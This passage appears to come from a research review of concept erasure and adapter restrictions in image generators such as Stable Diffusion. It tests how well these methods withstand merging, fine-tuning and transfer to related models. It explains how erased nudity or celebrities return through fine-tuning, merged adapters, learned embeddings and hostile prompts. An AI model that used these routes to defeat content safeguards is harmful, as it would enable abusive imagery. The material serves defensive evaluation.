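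The table in the paper doesn't make clear whether each row adds one adapter to the original model or to all the adapters above it. The CLIP scores for forbidden content fall steadily from the clothing row down, for both the edited and unedited versions, which would fit the second reading. If so, the final row combines six adapters at full strength, and interference between them may explain its low scores. *DyME* (2025) warns of a similar problem when erasure methods fuse a separate adapter for each concept. The paper has no sample images or quality scores for the merged models, which would help to settle this.

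A merge can also weaken the restriction without altering the edited file. If the match is perfect and the added adapter changes the same weights by M, the response to the forbidden word is

f(W + D̂ + M) = h(W + D) + fM

LoRAShield turns the first part into a harmless response but leaves the added adapter's own response, fM, unchanged. An adapter for backgrounds probably responds weakly to "nude", but one trained on explicit pictures could respond strongly, and the restriction would not cancel that response. Chen and colleagues list adapters that introduce unsafe content as an expected threat. The closest they came to testing one was the clothing adapter, which raised the unedited score only from 0.63 to 0.70, so the test covers ordinary merges much better than hostile ones.

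A platform could scan for explicit adapters or refuse to host them, but users can get them elsewhere. Checking files one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. *LoRango* (2026) demonstrates pairs of adapters that are each useful and appear harmless alone, but redirect the generated image when a user loads both.

### Retraining and copying

Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of fine-tuning an edited adapter. They argue that further training would ruin its normal use, so an attacker would gain nothing, and they make a similar argument about moving the adapter to an incompatible base model. Careless training on unrelated pictures may ruin an adapter, but users fine-tune adapters because it can also improve them. Anyone with the edited file can generate suitable training pictures with harmless prompts. Mixing these with forbidden material might restore the blocked content while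 preserving the likeness.

Results elsewhere give little reason to assume that the restriction would survive. In *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), for example, some base models began to produce erased objects again after fine-tuning. The training data can also matter a great deal. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) evaluated SaLoRA, which adds a fixed safety module to a language-model adapter before training. A Llama model trained this way on harmless data refused 99% of harmful requests. When 5% of the training data consisted of harmful answers, attacks succeeded 84% of the time on Llama and 88% on Qwen, another language model, compared with 94% to 96% with ordinary adapters. SaLoRA controls text and works differently from LoRAShield, so these results can't be used to predict how an edited image adapter would behave, but they are a reason to test both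 ordinary fine-tuning and direct relearning.

Chen and colleagues concede that someone with enough computing power could instead train a new adapter on the edited one's output. As with THEMIS, if that output consisted of ordinary portraits, the new adapter would not have the restriction.

Their own experiments suggest that the computing requirement is modest. They trained the Trump adapter, one of their four test cases, on pictures that another adapter had generated. They weren't trying to copy a protected file, and they didn't measure how closely the new adapter resembled the old one. But they considered the new adapter good enough to represent one worth protecting, so training on generated pictures is evidently practical.

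### Later work on restricting adapters

Later work on image models has not filled the gap in testing. *IdentityGuard* (2026) adds its restriction while the creator trains a model to draw a particular person or object. For prompts that combine this subject with a forbidden term, it trains the denoising network to make the same prediction as for the subject alone. Wu and colleagues found that a similar training target worked poorly for a word embedding, but *IdentityGuard*'s training can change the whole network rather than a single vector.

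In a test of 100 images generated from a prompt for nudity, the detector found 342 exposed or suggestive areas and other features without protection, 46 with Gandikota and colleagues' erasure method, and 2 with IdentityGuard. Much of IdentityGuard's apparent advantage over erasure comes from a category labelled "other". With each method, only one detection was explicit. IdentityGuard needs the training pictures, which a platform would not have. Its published experiments do not include further training or merging.

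Research on language models has produced closer equivalents to LoRAShield. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, edit a finished adapter without retraining it. They compare a model's weights before and after safety training to find the directions in which the training moved the weights. They then keep the part of the adapter that lies along those directions, shrink the rest, and use singular value decomposition to return the result to its original rank. They tested this on adapters trained on a mixture containing 5% unsafe examples. Editing the adapter reduced the success rate of attacks on a Llama model from 60.58% to 1.73% and lowered the model's instruction-following score from 82.96% to 79.20%.

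Such results can depend heavily on the model and settings. In the same experiments, an earlier editing method called SafeLoRA reduced attack success to 4.04% on a Gemma model but left it at 62.12% on Llama. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) found in separate tests that SafeLoRA reduced harmful compliance on a Llama model from 38.3% to 20.3%, but also raised refusals of harmless requests from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, another language model, SafeLoRA did not help until the researchers changed a threshold.

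Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (*You Snooze, You Lose*, 2026) offer one explanation for this inconsistency. They trained pairs of adapters that differed only in whether the training included safety examples, and compared their weights. The weight changes that made a medical adapter and a legal adapter safe had almost unrelated directions, so no single correction could work for both. Their system learns from many such pairs to predict a separate correction for each new adapter. It reduced average attack success from about 70% to 13%, and also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public site. LoRAShield also calculates a new edit for each adapter, so the problem of a single fixed correction does not directly apply to it.

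The language-model methods also address an easier problem, because they are meant for people who download an adapter, want it to be safe, and so have no reason to undo the edit. A platform that uses LoRAShield, however, has to restrict people who may want the forbidden content.

Other recent schemes protect adapters without restricting what they generate. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts adapters and parts of the base model so that only authorised users can run them properly, but those users could still make pictures the adapter's creator wanted to forbid. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) uses secret keys to control access to adapted language models. *LoRA-Key* (2026) adds a watermark that identifies an image adapter's creator.

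## Experiments that change the base model under a component

A user can leave a restricted component untouched and change the model it runs on, either by fine-tuning that model or by loading the component into a related model that somebody else has fine-tuned. Both changes test whether the restriction survives, because the component is still in use.

If a developer erases nudity from a model but the original is still online, a user can replace the erased model with the original, no matter how well the erasure would have withstood an attack. Wu and colleagues assume that an attacker can always get an unrestricted base model, so they put their restriction in the embedding. Restrictions in the base model make more sense when a company or platform controls which model runs. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* gives such controlled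 services as the intended use for its erased text encoder.

### Fine-tuning the model under an embedding

Wu and colleagues tested THEMIS on a modified base model by training Stable Diffusion 2 further on explicit images with a LoRA adapter. On the resulting model, the protection success rate was 96% with a protected embedding and 1% with an ordinary one.

The ordinary embedding's score of 1% makes this result more convincing than many of the others. In the main test of sexual material on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an ordinary embedding scored 47%, probably because the model often ignored the forbidden word. If the two tests used similar prompts, fine-tuning removed almost all of this accidental protection but hardly changed the protected embedding's score, which had been 97%. Nearly all of the remaining protection must therefore come from the backdoor.

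Wu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning did not greatly change the text encoder, so forbidden words could still trigger the backdoor. If the encoder stays the same, the embedding and a word such as "naked" still produce the description that leads to a teapot. The denoising network may have become better at drawing nudity, but it still receives that description, and training on explicit images probably did not remove its ability to draw teapots. Consistent with this explanation, pictures from forbidden prompts scored 0.7453 for similarity to the harmless image, the same as in the main test.

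The paper doesn't report how much the encoder changed or how long the training lasted. Training that deliberately changed the encoder would be a harder test, and based on the explanation, the backdoor might not survive it.

Fine-tuning may also have made the embedding less useful. With harmless prompts, the protected embedding's similarity to its subject was 0.61, compared with 0.80 in the main test. Wu and colleagues do not say whether both tests used the same subject, so the scores may not be comparable. If they are, the drop would support the paper's argument that attackers would avoid changing the base model because doing so damages the likeness.

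### Moving an embedding to another model

Embeddings cannot be transferred between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 because their vectors differ in length. Version 1.5 uses 768 numbers and version 2.1 uses 1,024, and each text encoder multiplies the vectors by matrices of a fixed size. Cutting or padding a vector would not help, because a given position represents something different in each encoder. The mismatch disables the subject along with the restriction, so a user who loads the Eiffel Tower embedding into the wrong family of models cannot use it to generate the tower.

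The vectors fit other models in the same family, and one of Wu and colleagues' results looks like evidence that the backdoor survives a move between them. They tested THEMIS on Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures from the commercial generator Midjourney. Protection was 98% with a protected embedding and 3% with an ordinary one.

However, Wu and colleagues could not have moved any of the embeddings from their main tests to Openjourney, because those vectors are too long for a model derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They must have trained another embedding on either Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Openjourney. They do not say which, but Openjourney is more likely because they report no results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. In that case, the 98% shows that the method works on a third model, but not whether a finished embedding works when moved to another model.

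Training an embedding on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and loading it into several of that model's descendants would settle the question with little effort. Wu and colleagues had little reason to do this, because they assume in their threat model that people use each embedding with the base model its creator specifies.

### Moving an adapter to a related model

Chen and colleagues considered attackers who move a LoRAShield adapter to another base model, but did not test this attack. They argue that a mismatched model produces poor pictures, which are useless to an attacker who wants convincing ones. They support this with a warning from Civitai that incompatible combinations may give unexpected or lower-quality results.

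The argument is reasonable for models with different architectures, but many base models are closely related. DreamShaper and Realistic Vision, the two variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, have 1.2 million and 1.6 million downloads on Civitai. An adapter for any of these three models will load into the other two. The paper lists a separate editing time for each combination of adapter and base model, which suggests that the researchers edited each adapter separately for each model and never moved an edited adapter from one model to another.

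A simple calculation shows what could go wrong. A perfect LoRAShield edit makes the edited adapter's response to a forbidden word, f(W + D̂), equal to the unedited adapter's response to a harmless one, h(W + D). Suppose the related model uses the same text encoder, but its weight matrix is W + E instead of W. Its response to the forbidden word is then

f(W + E + D̂) = h(W + E + D) + (f − h)E

The first term on the right is the harmless response that the edit should produce on the new model. The second is what the edit fails to cancel. It is small if fine-tuning changed the model's response to both words similarly, which seems likely for a model trained on landscapes. A model trained on explicit pictures may have learned a much stronger response to the forbidden word, which an edit calculated for the old model would leave in place.

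*LoRango* provides evidence that trained behaviour can move between related models. It hides an unwanted change to the picture in a pair of adapters. The researchers made four such pairs for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and loaded them without retraining into RealVisXL, a related model. They generated 100 images with each pair on each model.

| Hidden change | Attack success, SDXL | Attack success, RealVisXL | Size of effect, SDXL | Size of effect, RealVisXL |
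|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the object | 100% | 100% | 0.085 | 0.072 |
| Overall style | 98% | 96% | 0.037 | 0.019 |
| Material or appearance | 99% | 98% | 0.061 | 0.064 |
| Structure of the scene | 99% | 95% | 0.025 | 0.014 |

An AI model judged whether each attack succeeded. The size of the effect is a CLIP measure of how far the picture moved towards the attacker's target. For style and structure, the effect shrank by almost half, but the AI judge still rated nearly every attack a success.

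These results weaken Chen and colleagues' argument. The experiment did not measure general image quality on RealVisXL, but adapters whose hidden effects still appear in at least 95% of pictures have not stopped working. An attacker could therefore expect a restricted adapter to remain usable on a model closely related to the one it was made for.

The restriction would not necessarily remain equally effective. The LoRango adapters only have to add something to the picture, while a restriction has to cancel what the new model would otherwise draw, so a loss of strength that hardly affects the attack could matter more for the restriction. *LoRango* also limits its claim to compatible models and does not show that the same files would work on a different architecture.

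### An erasing adapter designed to be moved

Some researchers have designed restrictions specifically for reuse on other models. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, introduced SPM, a very small adapter that erases one concept. In each layer where it is active, it changes the output from Wx to

Wx + (r · x)s

where x is the layer's input. The vector r measures how strongly the input resembles the forbidden concept, and s is the correction that suppresses it. This is a LoRA adapter of rank 1, and it can add as little as 0.05% to the size of the model.

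Lyu and colleagues trained adapters to block specific concepts. One training loss makes the model's prediction for the forbidden concept match a modified prediction for a chosen substitute. A second loss keeps the predictions for other concepts unchanged, with most of its weight on concepts far from the forbidden one. To use an adapter with another model, a developer adds the same correction to that model's layers. They tested about 40 concepts and seven models, and reported that the adapters also work on derivatives such as Realistic Vision without retraining.

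Reusing an SPM is attractive because training one is slow. Chen and colleagues put the training time at about 29,700 seconds, or more than eight hours. But an SPM's correction is learned on one model, so, like a LoRAShield edit, it may be too weak for a derivative that responds more strongly to the forbidden concept.

Part of SPM is also software outside the weights. For every prompt, the software sets each adapter's strength according to how closely the prompt matches the concept it erases. It compares their CLIP encodings and checks how many of the concept's words appear in the prompt, then uses the higher score. This keeps an adapter that erases Van Gogh's style from altering images requested in Picasso's. Because this step happens in the software, the full method works only where someone trusted runs it.

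Civitai trains SPMs on separate concepts, merges them into one adapter, and uses it to block child sexual abuse material and what it calls toxic mature content in the image generator on its website. Its public code includes training settings for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Pony Diffusion, so even a regular user of SPMs is set up to train them on different models. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the adapter out.

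### Moving a restricted text encoder

A text encoder can be moved whole from one model to another. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which erases a concept from the encoder. In each of 1,000 rounds, a program searches for wording that brings the concept back, and training then adjusts the encoder to resist that wording. A set of 243 ordinary prompts helps preserve normal image quality.

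Zhang and colleagues chose the encoder partly because it gave better results. When they applied AdvUnlearn to the denoising network, hostile prompts still produced nudity in 65% of attempts. When they applied it to the encoder instead, the rate was 21%, with similar image quality. They then put the encoder they had trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 into three other models without further training. The table gives the attack success rate for nudity.

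| Base model | With its original encoder | With the AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 96% | 16% |
| Protogen | 83% | 43% |
| DreamShaper | 90% | 61% |

The restriction carried over fully to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its similarity to version 1.4. They also describe the encoder as effective on the other two models, but about three in five attacks on DreamShaper still succeeded. All four models used the same encoder, so the difference must have another cause. One likely cause is that DreamShaper's denoising network needs less prompting to generate nudity. Image quality fell somewhat on all the models.

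SPM does much worse against such attacks, even on the model it was trained for. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, hostile prompts recovered Van Gogh's style in 88% of attempts and churches in 94%, compared with 2% and 6% for AdvUnlearn. So even an SPM that worked equally well after being moved to another model would offer little protection against a determined user.

A learned word embedding can also get around a restricted encoder. Attackers using embeddings trained to represent the erased concept succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 39% of attempts for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh's style and 24% to 48% for four kinds of object. A new embedding can be any vector of the right length, so the attacker isn't limited to the vectors for ordinary words already in the encoder's table. An encoder that resists reworded prompts well may therefore be less reliable on a platform where users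 share embeddings.

### Transformer-based image models

Most tests described as transfer to newer models repeat the method on the new model. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports strong erasure on Flux, a transformer-based model, but the researchers ran their procedure on Flux itself. *LoRango*'s attacks succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts on Stable Diffusion 3 and 16 of 20 on Flux, in tests separate from the move to RealVisXL. Chen and colleagues also had to adapt LoRAShield for Stable Diffusion 3. These results suggest that the methods can be used on transformers, but they do not show that a finished file would keep working when moved to one.

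*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* moves a modified text encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Flux. Its method, HiRM, changes only the first block of CLIP's text encoder, training it so that the encoder's final output for a forbidden prompt points in a random direction. On three sets of hostile prompts, HiRM reduced the nudity rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 89–96% to 0–2%. When the researchers put the encoder into Flux without further training, the rate fell from about 88% to 38–44%.

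Flux also processes the prompt with a second encoder, T5, which HiRM leaves unchanged. The forbidden word can therefore still affect the image through T5, which probably explains much of the difference. Results from combining methods are consistent with this. EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for Flux, left nudity at 24% to 29% on the same prompts, and adding the HiRM encoder reduced this to 1% to 3%.

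An encoder edit that works well on the original model may not work on another. An earlier edit of the same CLIP encoder reduced the nudity rate to between 4% and 6% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, slightly worse than HiRM, but left it at 52% to 64% on Flux. With more ordinary prompts on Flux, the rate was 4.4% with the earlier edit, 4.5% with no edit and 3.2% with HiRM.

Some newer models use a large vision-language model instead of CLIP. Developers could not reuse a restricted CLIP encoder in these models and would have to build the restriction again.

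### What the old and new models need to share

For a word embedding, the most important shared part is the text encoder. The restriction survives only if the embedding's vector fits the encoder and the encoder still combines it with forbidden words as before. The denoising network can change substantially, as in Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning test, provided it still produces the harmless image when prompted for it.

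To keep working on a new base model, an edited or erasing adapter needs the model to have layers of the same shape and an encoder that represents words in the same way. The model's response to the forbidden words must also be close to the response the adapter was built to cancel. A restricted encoder doesn't depend on the shape of the denoising network's layers, but it works only if all the text passes through it and the network doesn't produce the forbidden content from the weaker cues that remain.

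Moving a component to a completely incompatible base model poses little danger, because the component does not work there. Moving it to a nearly identical one, such as from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.5, seems to preserve the restriction. The risk is greatest with models in between, which are similar enough to run the component but have learned to produce more of the content it is meant to block. Popular community models often fit this description, but no published tests have moved THEMIS embeddings or LoRAShield adapters to one.

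## Experiments on erased base models after ordinary fine-tuning

Concept erasure puts the restriction in the base model's weights, so fine-tuning the model changes those weights directly. To measure resurgence, the return of an erased concept, researchers have fine-tuned erased models on pictures that do not contain the concept. In some experiments this training reversed the erasure almost completely, and in others it had little effect.

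### How the main methods erase a concept

Gandikota and colleagues' method, ESD, retrains the denoising network. An image model can estimate the noise in a picture with a prompt or without one, and the difference between the two estimates is the prompt's effect on the picture. ESD trains the model to reverse that effect for the forbidden concept. Let ε₀ be a frozen copy of the original network, ε_θ the network in training, c the concept's encoded name and ∅ an empty prompt. Training minimises the average of

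‖ε_θ(z, t, c) − [ε₀(z, t, ∅) − η(ε₀(z, t, c) − ε₀(z, t, ∅))]‖²

where η sets how strongly the model steers away. One version, ESD-x, trains only the cross-attention layers, and another, ESD-u, trains the denoising network more widely.

UCE (unified concept editing) involves no gradual training. Like LoRAShield, it makes a forbidden word's encoding f produce the same keys and values as a harmless substitute h, but it edits the base model's own matrix W. The new matrix W′ minimises

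Σ‖fW′ − hW‖² + Σ‖pW′ − pW‖²

The first sum covers the concepts to erase, and the second covers the encodings p of concepts to keep. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer directly. The rest of the denoising network does not change, including whatever it uses to draw the concept.

When a sentence is encoded, the encodings of the words around a forbidden name also contain information about that name. MACE (mass concept erasure) first uses a formula to edit cross-attention so that the model treats those words as it would if they appeared beside a substitute. It then trains the model to suppress the concept itself.

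*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways erasure could work. A method might make the concept unlikely, so that the model can no longer draw it well under any prompt. Or it might disrupt the way the prompt guides the model to the concept, leaving the model's ability to draw it largely intact.

To tell these apart, they erased ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. With ordinary prompts, the erased concept appeared in fewer than 5% of images for every method. When they trained a new word embedding to represent the concept, it appeared in 71% of images with UCE, 66% with ESD-x and 32% with ESD-u. With gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to become worse at the concept, the figure was below 1%. In another test, the original model carried out the first five of 50 denoising steps and the erased model did the rest.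 The concept appeared in 43% of images with UCE and 1% with gradient ascent.

Lu and colleagues therefore place UCE and ESD among the methods that disrupt guidance. Gradient ascent removes more but does more damage. A classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52% of the images generated after gradient ascent, compared with 70% to 75% for UCE and the two versions of ESD. The division is not absolute, and Lu and colleagues name MACE among the methods whose results depend on the kind of test.

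If a model can still draw a concept after erasure, further training might easily reconnect that ability to the prompt. This happens with ESD in many experiments. UCE is harder to explain, because it leaves the most of that ability intact in Lu and colleagues' tests, but models erased with it often change least under fine-tuning.

### Training on other people, characters and objects

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, first posted October 2024) reports the broadest test of resurgence. A later version expanded the test to seven erasure methods and four tasks: erasing 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm.

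They then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on permitted material of the same general kind. For the celebrity task, they used 25 pictures of each of ten other celebrities. For unsafe content, they used prompts that had produced no inappropriate images in ten attempts. They trained a LoRA adapter in most cases and all the weights for UCE. The table gives the share of images in which software recognised the erased content, before and after fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4.

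| Erased content | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrities | 14% → 95% | 4% → 39% | 0.1% → 0.4% |
| Iron Man | 0% → 10% | 10% → 27% | 0% → 0% |
| Three kinds of object | 19% → 99% | 5% → 3% | 2% → 3% |
| Unsafe content | 55% → 84% | 28% → 32% | 65% → 67% |

The celebrity results are the easiest to interpret, because the detector recognises more than 99% of the original model's celebrity pictures. ESD lost nearly all of its erasure and MACE lost over a third. Another method, EraseDiff, went from 0% to 69%, so a method with a perfect score before fine-tuning could still do badly afterwards. The Iron Man results are much less certain, because that test used only five prompts and the reported margin on MACE's 27% is 17 percentage points.

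ESD did no better on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Fine-tuning raised the rate of recognisable celebrities from 29% to 93% and the rate of unsafe content from 16% to 78%. The second increase is particularly bad for ESD because it had erased unsafe content fairly well before the fine-tuning.

Much shorter training can also bring a concept back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, the detector recognised them in 12% of images following 20 steps of training on 250 pictures. Training for 1,000 steps on 50 pictures gave 16%. Both figures include whatever MACE had failed to erase, which was 4% in the main celebrity test.

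Erased content also sometimes appeared in response to prompts for something else. After MACE had erased automobiles, for example, a fine-tuned model drew one when prompted for an airplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues counted such cases among about 2,000 prompts for permitted objects, excluding those where the erased object had already appeared before fine-tuning. The highest rate for any method was 0.77%, or about 15 images, and some of these may be classifier errors. ESD had almost no such cases, even though 99% of the objects it erased came back on request. The problem is therefore small for an individual user, but a service that generates millions of images might produce thousands of such cases.

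The fine-tuning images in the celebrity test were generated. If they came from the original Stable Diffusion, training on them may have made the erased model more like the original again, and real photographs might have less of this effect. Later experiments used images from other sources and still found resurgence, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### How much of UCE's stability is real

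On unsafe content, UCE's score rose only from 65% to 67%. Suriyakumar and colleagues had chosen test prompts that produced inappropriate images at least 70% of the time, according to the data set's labels. UCE had therefore removed little of the unsafe content, so fine-tuning had little erasure to undo.

MACE would be a much better choice than UCE for a developer who wanted to block this material, although UCE's score was slightly more stable. MACE's score rose four points, from 28% to 32%, but was still less than half of UCE's final rate.

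The celebrity result does not have this flaw. UCE had reduced recognition of the erased people to 0.1%, and 1,000 steps of training on other celebrities raised it only to 0.4%. The object result is similar. This is probably because UCE gives an erased name nearly the same keys and values as its substitute, and training on pictures of other people does little to separate the two again. ESD instead makes many small changes through training, which further training on similar pictures may undo.

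Even this stability has limited value on a platform where users share embeddings. Lu and colleagues' tests showed that a new embedding can bring the concept back without changing the base model. An erased model could therefore pass a fine-tuning test and still produce the forbidden content for anyone who downloads such an embedding.

### Training on pictures of a dog

*Erased but Recoverable* uses training closer to what a hobbyist might do. The researchers erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on four pictures of one dog. The table shows attack success rates with ordinary prompts before and after training with DreamBooth, a common method for teaching a model a particular subject. SPM, from Lyu and colleagues, is a small adapter that erases concepts. Forget-Me-Not changes cross-attention, and Co-Erasing uses both pictures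 and text to identify what to remove.

| Method | Guns | Nudity | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 44% → 50% | 2% → 8% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 28% → 54% | 2% → 2% |
| SPM | 22% → 24% | 44% → 58% | 42% → 50% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% → 30% | 52% → 83% | 32% → 40% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 2% → 30% | 2% → 8% |

ESD's rise to 24% for guns is far smaller than its rise to 95% for celebrities. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned the ESD model with a LoRA adapter, and when the dog training also used one, guns appeared in only 6% of images, which makes the difference even larger. All the gun rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be if each test used 50 images. If so, UCE's rise from 8% to 10% means very little, because it is a difference of one image.

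UCE's result for nudity is much harder to dismiss, because UCE had achieved some real erasure and lost much of it after training on images of a dog. The nudity rate nearly doubled after DreamBooth training, and reached 53% with a LoRA adapter and 58% with Custom Diffusion. Many of the test prompts describe paintings or portraits without naming nudity, so they may depend less on the particular words that UCE edits. This would help explain why UCE's erasure of a celebrity's name lasted better, though the experiments do not test this.

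Fine-tuning may also repair some of the general damage from erasure. After DreamBooth training, the gun-erased ESD model followed ordinary prompts more closely, with its CLIP score rising from 0.302 to 0.312. This was the largest increase, followed by Co-Erasing's, and guns also returned most often with these two methods. The training might be restoring useful abilities and the forbidden one together, but the same pattern does not appear for nudity or Van Gogh's style.

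Tests that use only ordinary prompts can underestimate the damage to a restriction. After DreamBooth training, the success rate of prompts designed to get around the erasure rose from 20% to 51% for guns on the ESD model and from 12% to 77% for nudity on the Co-Erasing model. The Co-Erasing model lost most of its resistance to such prompts after a short period of training on images of a dog.

### Longer training on related subjects

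In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) trained erased models on ten other concepts, one after another. For a model that could no longer draw golf balls, these included golf clubs, tennis balls and piano keyboards. They used 50 pictures of each concept and trained on them eight times before moving to the next.

The researchers tried to keep the erased concept out of the training pictures. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3, told it to leave out golf balls where they were likely to appear, and used a classifier to remove pictures that still showed them. The table gives the share of test images that classifiers matched to the erased concept before training and after training on all ten concepts.

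| Erased concept | Unedited model | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98% | 0% → 54% | 0% → 15% | 1% → 11% |
| Dog | 100% | 18% → 100% | 28% → 49% | 0% → 5% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 0% → 39% | 3% → 24% | 0% → 2% |
| Brad Pitt | 68% | 3% → 54% | 4% → 33% | 4% → 24% |
| Nudity | 95% | 24% → 73% | 16% → 70% | No rate reported |

The methods rank in broadly the same order as in Suriyakumar and colleagues' celebrity test, with the most resurgence for ESD and the least for UCE. UCE showed no resurgence in that test, but here the classifier found Brad Pitt in 24% of its images after training, over a third of the rate for the unedited model. UCE had only partly erased Van Gogh's style to begin with, and training raised the rate from 31% to 53%.

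These classifiers may be less strict than the celebrity detector in the earlier study. Before any fine-tuning, they detected Angelina Jolie in 34% of images from the UCE model meant to erase her, and Lionel Messi in 24%. Some of those matches could be mistakes. The tests appear to use about 100 images each, so a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence.

MACE did much worse on nudity than its results for objects would suggest. The rate reached 68% after only the first four of the ten concepts. By the paper's combined measure, however, nudity never returned to the MACE model. That measure also requires the CLIP score, which compares each picture with its whole prompt, to come within 0.02 of the unedited model's score. MACE's score stayed near 0.23, compared with 0.32 for the unedited model. The pictures may therefore have matched their prompts poorly while still containing nudity.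 For someone trying to prevent nude images, the classifier's 70% matters more than the combined measure, unless many of the detections were false.

Sample images in *The Illusion of Unlearning* also show nudity returning to a UCE model. Together with the dog experiment, this suggests that nudity is harder to keep out than a named object or person. Nudity appears in many poses, settings and styles, so an erasure method that works through a few words may leave much of it untouched.

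### Whether similar training material explains the gap

Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned models from which ESD had erased a concept. The erasure of celebrities nearly vanished after training on pictures of other celebrities, but the erasure of guns mostly held after training on pictures of a dog. This may be because celebrities resemble one another more than dogs resemble guns.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this idea in the first version of their paper, which concentrated on MACE. They sorted possible training subjects into three groups by their CLIP similarity to the erased concepts, and trained on ten subjects from each group. Resurgence was about the same in all three. They then trained the celebrity-erased model on objects and the object-erased model on celebrities, and much less of the erased content returned, especially for celebrities. For MACE, resurgence therefore depended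 on the general kind of training material, but not on how similar the material was to the erased concepts within that kind. Similarly, in a simplified linear model in the later version, the pull towards the erased concept is stronger when the new material overlaps with it.

The captions also differed between the celebrity and object tasks. In the celebrity task, training captions and test prompts both included phrases such as "a portrait of" followed by a name, but the dog's caption had little in common with many of the gun prompts. In experiments on text, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that similar sentence structure, more than similar subject matter, caused erased information to return after harmless training. If this also holds for images, the smaller return of guns could partly reflect the different wording. An experiment could separate the effects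 of wording and subject matter by training on celebrities with unfamiliar captions and on dogs with the captions used in testing.

The nudity results indicate that the erased concept itself matters, as well as its similarity to the fine-tuning images. Pictures of one dog have no more obvious connection to nudity than to guns, yet UCE's rate rose by 26 points for nudity and 2 for guns. Forget-Me-Not's rose by 31 points for nudity and 4 for guns.

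Resurgence also increased sharply with the number of concepts erased, in tests that used ESD to erase 1, 5, 10 and 100 celebrities. The 95% figure comes from the test with 100 celebrities, whereas the gun experiment erased a single concept. The Iron Man test also erased only one, and ESD's rate rose to just 10% after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on other fictional characters. That is lower than the 24% for guns after DreamBooth training on a dog, although the tests differ in several ways and the Iron Man sample is small.

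The amount of training also differed, with 1,000 steps on 250 pictures for celebrities and 200 steps on four pictures for guns. George and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. Their ESD model had also lost only one concept, but golf balls appeared in 34% of images after training on four other concepts and 53% after seven. Each stage added both new concepts and more steps, so the increase could have come from more training or from concepts more similar to the erased one. The paper also describes the order of the concepts in two opposite ways, so it is unclear whether the most similar came first or last.

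Similarity therefore probably explains part of the gap, but the evidence does not show that it explains most of it. The long list of erased celebrities and the longer training are at least equally plausible causes. A developer who gets a good result after a short run on one unrelated subject, such as a dog, can infer little about what would happen if someone fine-tuned the model on thousands of portraits.

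### The size of the original edit

How a developer configures the erasure can matter more than how a user fine-tunes the model. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments with the erasure method MACE, training a LoRA adapter brought back roughly as much erased content as training all the weights. The choice of replacement concept had a larger effect. Replacing a celebrity with "a female celebrity" led to more resurgence than replacing her with "a person", and replacing a ship with "ground" led to less than replacing it with "object".

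They suggest that a close substitute requires only a small change to the weights, which later training can easily undo. A setting that penalises large changes gave similar results for celebrities. Above a certain penalty, the detector recognised the erased people in more than half of the images after fine-tuning. Changing the penalty made no clear difference for ships, perhaps because "ground" was already a distant substitute.

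Research on image classifiers supports the view that small edits often leave the original knowledge in place. *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) found that training only on permitted examples could raise accuracy on the supposedly forgotten ones from about 50% to nearly 100%. A model trained from scratch without the forgotten examples stayed at 50% after the same treatment, so the permitted examples alone could not have taught the missing material. The distance between the original and edited weights helped predict which models would resist this recovery. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes much of the apparent success of unlearning methods to a mismatch between a model's internal features and its final classification layer. Image generators have no such layer, but Lu and colleagues found a similar problem in ESD and UCE, where the ability to generate the erased content was largely intact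 but its connection to the prompt was broken.

Larger edits can damage permitted images, so they are not always better. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, erasing unsafe content with the SDD method left the model unable to produce usable images of any kind, and they excluded that result. When applied to celebrities, SDD erased too little. The detector still recognised 56% of the people it was meant to erase before fine-tuning and 97% afterwards.

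## Experiments on safeguards designed to withstand retraining

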